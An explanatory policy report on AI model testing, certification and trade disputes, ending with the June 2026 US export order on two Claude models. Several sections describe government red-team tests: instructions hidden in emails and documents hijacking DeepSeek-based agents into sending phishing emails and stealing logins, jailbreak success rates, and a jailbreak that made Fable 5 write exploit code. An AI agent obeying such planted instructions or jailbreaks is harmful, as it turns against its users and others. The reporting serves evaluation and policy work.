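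The EU has already lost a comparable argument before a WTO panel. Its energy rules required foreign-controlled gas network operators to pass an extra assessment of the risk to energy supply. Russia complained, and in 2018 the panel found that the assessment discriminated against foreign-controlled companies in three member states and that the EU had not justified it on public-order grounds. The EU appealed, but the appeal was never decided.

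CMS recommends treating ownership as one factor alongside encryption, access controls and staffing, which it considers more consistent with the EU's procurement commitments. That would be legally safer, but each auditor would have to judge whether the technical controls outweigh a foreign parent company's legal power, a judgment that ownership rules are meant to avoid.

### How far a government can judge its own security

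A government might rely on the security exception for the most sensitive contracts. Two sets of rulings on trade in goods show how much freedom the exception would give it.

Ukraine complained in 2016 that Russia was blocking the transit of Ukrainian goods to Central Asia. Russia replied that only the government invoking the security exception could judge whether it applied. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected that claim and decided for itself whether there was a "war or other emergency in international relations". It found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 qualified. The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith. It then asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect those interests, and ruled in Russia's favor.

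The United States was less successful in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The United States argued that panels had no authority to review its security decisions. The panels reviewed them anyway and found that the worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

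The GPA's security exception also contains the phrase "it considers necessary". It doesn't require an emergency, but it applies only to certain kinds of purchase. A panel that followed the earlier rulings would probably let France decide what protection its military cloud needs, but would itself decide whether a payroll system for school staff was indispensable for national security. The United States could hardly ask for a stricter review, because it has insisted that no panel may review security decisions at all.

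### A ruling without an appeal court

Even a clear American victory might have little effect. WTO members adopt a panel's report almost automatically unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case and has had fewer since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. An appeal now leaves the report unadopted, so the winning side can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023 and kept its tariffs. The EU has criticised this tactic, but it could do the same if it lost a case over cloud services.

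Japan, Canada and Singapore, which Bauer names as possible complainants, could obtain a final ruling because they and the EU have joined an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals. The United States has not joined. An American bidder would gain little from the European courts either, since they generally refuse to annul EU laws for breaching WTO agreements.

### American pressure outside the WTO

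The US government has relied more on publicity, tariffs and bilateral deals. In *The Global Battle for Data Control* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist compared the government's last two annual reports on trade barriers. The 2025 report had sections on cloud rules in China, South Korea and the EU, but never used the term "sovereign cloud". According to Geist, references to cloud services and data localisation rose by about 50 per cent in the 2026 report, which added Canada's sovereign cloud plans and Japan's subsidies for domestic AI computing.

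The 2026 report objects to SecNumCloud's requirements for 61 per cent EU ownership and immunity from non-EU law, and says France's definition of sensitive data could shut out more foreign suppliers. It also predicts that the EU's cloud scheme will become compulsory for parts of the public sector. Geist criticises the report for putting open, rule-based procurement in the same category as China's ban on foreign cloud providers, and for never mentioning the CLOUD Act, which prompted many of these rules. His criticism is fair, although a report on barriers to American exports was unlikely to discuss how American law contributed to them. The report appeared two months before the Cloud and AI Development Act, so the 2027 edition will be the first that can cover the Act.

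The administration's threats have been broader. In April 2025, the day before the president's "reciprocal" tariffs were due to take effect, his adviser Peter Navarro listed data localisation among the "non-tariff weapons" used against American exports, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reported. In September 2025, after the EU fined Google, President Trump threatened an investigation under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs or other restrictions on countries whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory, without waiting for a WTO ruling. In December 2025, the Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Capgemini, which owns half of Bleu. These threats were mainly about fines, taxes and platform regulation, but the US government could use section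 301 against cloud rules too.

Section 301 has become more important since the president lost another tariff power. In February 2026, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, he ended some of his tariffs and introduced a temporary import surcharge (JETRO, 2026). Such a surcharge can last only 150 days unless Congress extends it, while section 301 tariffs can last for years.

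According to Propp, the administration had not retaliated on behalf of American technology companies by June 2026. He thinks the Commission designed the four levels partly to head off American objections, since they resemble FedRAMP. However, foreign companies can qualify for FedRAMP's highest level. American cloud companies had complained to the Commerce Department, which had quietly begun talks with European officials. Bauer estimated that retaliation over the earlier cloud scheme could affect up to $12 billion of EU goods exports, depending on how widely the scheme applied.

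The pressure may also have strengthened European support for sovereignty clauses. In *Digital sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp (2026) argue that the administration's hostility has so far accelerated Europe's efforts to become less dependent. Propp adds that after the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, many Europeans concluded that they could no longer rely on American cloud companies. By 2026, most of the northern governments that had resisted the French position supported it.

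### What the 2025 joint statement promised

In point 13 of the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, the EU and the United States "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity". This is a modest promise to hold talks on certification, with no deadline and no list of products or services. The wording on cars is firmer, since both sides "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards".

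Under a 1998 agreement, the EU can accept American assessors for its rules on radio equipment. Point 13 also confirms that this includes the cybersecurity requirements, which had become compulsory three weeks before the statement. An American body can therefore check the security of a baby monitor, for example, for the European market.

The statement does not mention cloud certification or provider ownership. Both sides promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU's only specific concession on them is that it will not adopt network usage fees. The United States could call the Cloud and AI Development Act an unjustified barrier, and the EU could reply that public order justifies it. Neither could enforce its view because the framework, as GMF's *Trade explainer* (2025) points out, is not legally binding.

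Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026) says that the United States had signed reciprocal trade agreements with nine partners when the 2026 trade barrier report came out, but had only a framework with the EU. No cybersecurity recognition agreement is publicly known to have followed. Negotiators would have the best chance of agreeing to recognize test reports for equipment, because the 1998 agreement gives them a working model and neither government has to accept the other's view of which owners are safe.

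## Who tests AI models today and whose results count abroad

Recognition agreements depend on having test results or certificates to recognise, and few exist for advanced AI models. As of December 2026, no government certified these models as safe in the way Germany's BSI certifies meter gateways. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | Must the system pass? | What comes out | Accepted abroad? |
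|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Yes, from December 2027 | Declaration or certificate | In every EU state, but no agreement with other countries |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | No fixed pass mark, but binding duties | Reports to the EU's AI Office | No |
| US government testing | CAISI, a federal centre | No | Test report, not always public | No |
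| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company | No | Audit findings | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | No | Test report | No, but some joint tests |
| China's filing system | The provider or a hired assessor, then the authorities | Yes, for public services | Permission to operate | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private auditor | No | Certificate for the organisation | Widely, among accreditation bodies |

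Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the ISO standard lead to certificates. China's system works like licensing, and the other schemes are forms of testing or auditing.

### The EU's assessors for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates most AI by its use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls part of a medical device. Their providers must manage risks, document the data and design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also complete a conformity assessment before selling a system.

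For most listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does this assessment itself and signs a declaration. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is required mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers have not fully applied the official European standards, and for AI in products that already need an outside check under older law, as many medical devices do. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

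A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can ask for the training data. If that isn't enough, it can demand access to the model itself. Its certificates last up to four years for listed uses and up to five for products.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state and to be independent of the provider and its competitors, but it sets no limit on foreign ownership. The British Standards Institution already assesses medical devices for the EU market through a Dutch subsidiary, and an American testing company could do the same for AI. The control test that the FCC applies to laboratories is much stricter.

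Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets assessors outside the EU do the work of notified bodies, but only if the EU has an agreement with their country. If Japan had such an agreement, a laboratory in Osaka could certify a face recognition system against the European requirements for all 27 member states. The Act's preamble asks the Commission to pursue these agreements, but none is publicly known to cover the Act. The 1998 agreement with the United States covers only the sectors it lists, and AI is not among them.

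Notified bodies also have little to do yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the supporting standards. They first put a draft standard, on quality management, out for public consultation in October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The standards matter to foreign assessors too, because without them laboratories in Osaka and Munich could reasonably test the same system in different ways.

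### Outside evaluators for the largest models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through simulated attacks. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. No notified body is involved and nobody issues a certificate.

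Most large developers rely on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception is generous because developers have some influence over how attractive the job is to evaluators.

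The code doesn't require evaluators to be European. A company in California can test an American model, and the developer can send the findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office then reaches its own view of the findings, much as a German certification body would with a Japanese test report. This requires no treaty, but the EU has not promised to accept the result.

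Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other Western government has such strong powers over AI testing. But the code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two models could comply after passing different tests.

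### American testing and its secret framework

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Most of its published evaluations carry the name CAISI.

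CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026, three companies agreed to let it test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, a presidential order created a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to their models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

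The US government finished the framework in August but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer could train a model to do well on known questions and an attacker could learn from them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the attack tests classified while publishing the computing power or abilities that trigger a review. Developers would then at least know whether the framework covers them.

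The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the framework amounts to licensing. The government had used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, so a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary test. Even so, the framework has no public pass mark and no certificate. A Japanese ministry could not accept an American result as equivalent to its own without knowing what the Americans had tested.

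CAISI's other duties would also make a foreign government hesitate. NIST tasks it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. CAISI can still run honest tests under that mandate, but a French official would be right to read the methods closely before relying on a favourable report about an American model.

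CAISI's tests could soon affect sales. CAISI has an agreement to support evaluations when agencies procure AI, made with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government (NIST). A voluntary test can become hard to avoid once buyers ask for the result, as governments feared would happen with the European cloud certificate.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

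Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks this, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

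The dates were set in December, after the companies met with the government's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

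The auditors will therefore start before the standards are due. Those standards are also internal, so the auditors could measure each of the six companies against a different standard. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences. Unlike a certification scheme, the accord for now has no common owner, no accreditation of auditors and no certificate that a company could lose. Each company also chooses its own auditor.

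The published commitments don't restrict the auditor's nationality or ownership. A British evaluator could apparently audit OpenAI, and so could an American firm with a large Chinese business, the kind of tie that led the FCC to investigate UL Solutions. An auditor of the controls on an unreleased model may learn how to get around them, which is much more sensitive information than a baby monitor's radio emissions. The omission probably reflects the accord's two-page length more than a considered decision that ownership is unimportant.

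Congress may replace some of this with law. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Tech Policy Press discusses, includes independent audits and security testing. None had become law by early December.

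### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public work concerns Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. So CAISI can test them without the developer's consent.

The first large study appeared in September 2025 and is summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The gaps in ability were largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more than the best DeepSeek model.

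The security gaps were wider. In one test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would come across while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some of the agents sent phishing emails or stole login details in a simulation. In another test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

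Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that the study showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results supported a warning about those DeepSeek models, but not about foreign AI in general. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried to hijack this model from another Chinese company with 31 publicly known attacks, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones.

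GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI gave the American models an advantage in these comparisons by testing them with the extra filters that their developers run around the model, while testing GLM-5.2 without any. That matches how a company would use a downloaded model, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model better. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, whatever the developer's nationality.

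CAISI's independence from developers is most useful when its results contradict theirs. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on them. On one of these private benchmarks, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known public benchmark the scores were closer, at 74 and 81. CAISI also reported a result in DeepSeek's favour: V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

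Testers have not yet agreed on a method. GLM-5.2's scores in mathematics were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that its developer recommended. CAISI also warns that its scores on one popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and computing budgets. Common Criteria members had a similar problem and lowered their recognition limit in 2014 because the same level could mean different work in different laboratories. An agreement to accept another country's AI scores would first have to specify the prompts, tools and computing budgets to be used.

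### China's test before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company tests the service or hires someone to do so, and the authorities review the results and run their own tests.

A technical document from 2024, which became the national standard GB/T 45654 in 2025, sets out the requirements. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, unreliable answers and content that violates "core socialist values". The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per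 cent of a set that it ought to answer, which stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

These pass marks are clearer than any in the American or European arrangements. But they mainly measure what a service says to the public, and would be little help in judging whether a model could break into a power company's network. Western institutes spend much of their effort testing for that kind of ability.

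The 2024 document also required companies that built a service on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities. This created a barrier to foreign models without mentioning ownership, much like South Korea's encryption rule. The system has no procedure for accepting a foreign assessment, and other governments do not treat a Chinese filing as evidence that a model is safe.

### Does political content belong in a security test?

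CAISI has also tested political answers, but to see whether models repeat misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. In its DeepSeek study it asked 190 open questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with them in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

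Language made a larger difference in the next study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. The 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no political measure, though CAISI's mandate still includes "malign foreign influence".

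There is a reasonable case for measuring this bias. A foreign ministry that used a model to summarise Chinese news would want to know that the model repeats official claims as fact, and few users could discover this from their own questions. Influence over what millions of people read is also a security concern, broadly defined. The bias is more than an American suspicion, because Chinese developers have to satisfy a regulator that tests for political content.

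A political score causes difficulty when it counts towards a finding that a model is secure. China and the United States would both treat a hijacked agent that steals passwords as a failure. But a model that plainly describes how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 would presumably score well with CAISI, while its provider could lose permission to operate in China. CAISI also measured agreement only with the Chinese government's claims, so a model that repeated American or Russian official claims could get an excellent score.

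The accuracy of a model's political answers therefore deserves a separate test that covers several governments' claims in several languages. Political behaviour would belong in a security evaluation if it harmed users, for example if a model wrote weaker code for a Tibetan charity than for a bank. Combining the political and security scores would make the security findings easier to dismiss as propaganda, including findings about hijacking that a Chinese company would want to know.

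### British tests and the international network

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests American models mostly with their developers' cooperation. It cannot block a release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the institute's 95 narrow cyber tasks, which span four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models the institute had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI did not need British approval to sell the model, and the test result did not count as approval.

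The institute also tests Chinese models, so its results can be compared with CAISI's. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. The two government testers used their own methods and reached compatible results, which is better evidence than either result alone.

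In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The results are in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

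In another test, Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. The two institutes gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on this benchmark, two weeks after CAISI alone had given it 21.4 per cent. The difference is small and did not change the ranking, but it would matter if a model had to score below a fixed limit before release.

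With joint testing, neither government has to recognise the other's results, because both take part and publish one result. But joint testing takes much more staff time than reading a foreign report. The British and American institutes had already practised it on pre-release American models in 2024, but few other countries have a comparable relationship with the companies or with each other.

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of a wider group, an international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. Its founding members included Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Kenya and the EU, but not China. Members have run several joint tests. In the first, in 2024, they used an open model from Meta to see whether institutes could compare results. In the second, they tested two open models in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English.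 They also found that the software grading the answers made mistakes that human speakers had to correct. A third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, including the risk that they leak private data or help with fraud.

These exercises were meant to improve methods, and no model passed or failed. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and has published key practices and open questions for evaluators (NIST). This work resembles the early work on shared Common Criteria profiles, but the network's members have not agreed to accept one another's results. Some basic guidance is also unfinished. CAISI is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

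### A certificate for the company

A company that wants an AI certificate accepted in many countries can already get one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks, how staff assess a system's effects and what they do after an incident. Amazon's cloud business obtained a certificate in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

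The auditor is a private certification body, normally accredited. Accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work through an international arrangement, so a Japanese customer can generally rely on a certificate from an accredited British auditor. Governments don't have to accept the certificate for their own legal purposes. Like certificates for other ISO management standards, it usually lasts three years, with yearly checks. The standard has no rules about who owns the company or where the company keeps its models.

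The auditor looks at records and interviews staff. For example, the auditor might check that Anthropic tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and that someone reviews the results. The auditor does not run those tests or judge whether the model is safe to release. A company with excellent procedures could still build a model that is easy to hijack.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, while the EU AI Act requires protection of people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act. A hiring software provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have some of the paperwork ready but will still have to carry out the EU assessment.

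## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its newest public model, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June. Anthropic already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and American and British government testers had examined the new model's safeguards, but neither the certificate nor the testing kept the model on the market. Unlike the French and FCC ownership rules, this order restricted who could use a product.

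### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

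Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower trick. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

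Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain what had prompted the order. Bloomberg obtained his letter, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa in New York as well as users abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder because requests also come from company software and autonomous agents, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable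 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. If 400 engineers at a bank share a coding tool, Anthropic may see only the bank's account. The bank could have checked its engineers' citizenship or residency papers within a few weeks, but the order took effect immediately.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was and how the company responded. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials gave the same account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, adding that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The officials had also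 told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new order on AI. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that nobody had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic later tried the reported exploit on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that result is right, the order took very little away from attackers, who could have used another model. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

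The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of the jailbreak, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. The government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such analysis is the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

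A restriction by nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials thought that some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The restriction fits that concern better, but it is unclear whether the concern contributed to the order of 12 June.

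### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that the June letter had no interagency review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department had never used one to cut off all foreign nationals worldwide.

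The order could reach people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to India.

This rule fits model weights, the numbers that make up a model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. It fits ordinary use much less well, because the weights stay on the server while a user sends questions and receives answers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on this advice since.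 In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not already cover it.

The government could respond in two ways. First, it could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests a second argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, a cyberattack tool. This argument is better, but the letter restricted the models themselves, including all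 their harmless answers.

The order's breadth was a further problem. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that might help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That rule could support a ban on Chinese military users, but it is hard to see how it could justify barring civilians in Canada. He also cited a law on emerging technologies that allows interim controls. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked on 18 June whether the department had followed that law's requirements for interagency review and public notice.

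Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", which seems right for weights, but the critics have the stronger case on a worldwide ban on using the models. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling on its legality is publicly known.

### Who got the models back, and on what terms

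| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Small group of partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Cleared for more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations; wider access still under discussion |

The 26 June letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The original order had barred them, although some may have been the people best able to repair the safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

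Before the department lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, with blocked requests passed to an older model, but also interferes with harmless programming work more often than before. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is awkward for the government because Fable 5 already had the old safeguards when the department restricted it.

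The withdrawal also came with commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists those in Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's own, more specific list includes giving government testers early access to the most capable models and their safeguards, allocating a large amount of computing power to government research, and working on a common security standard for the industry.

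Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" suggests a licensing system, but the department had published no test that a model must pass. In August, a group of senators complained in a letter that the parties had negotiated "outside of public view" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

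The president's testing framework is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, and no export order is publicly known. Anthropic's experience probably made such a request harder to refuse, though OpenAI has not said so.

### European reactions and the Cloud and AI Development Act

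European politicians mostly treated the shutdown as proof that Europe depended too heavily on American technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said others can unplug infrastructure they control. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

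The timing of this complaint was a little awkward, because the Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June, and the Act's upper levels would exclude companies from partner countries because of who owns them. Still, the Act would give companies published criteria and years to prepare, while Anthropic's customers lost access to both models within hours.

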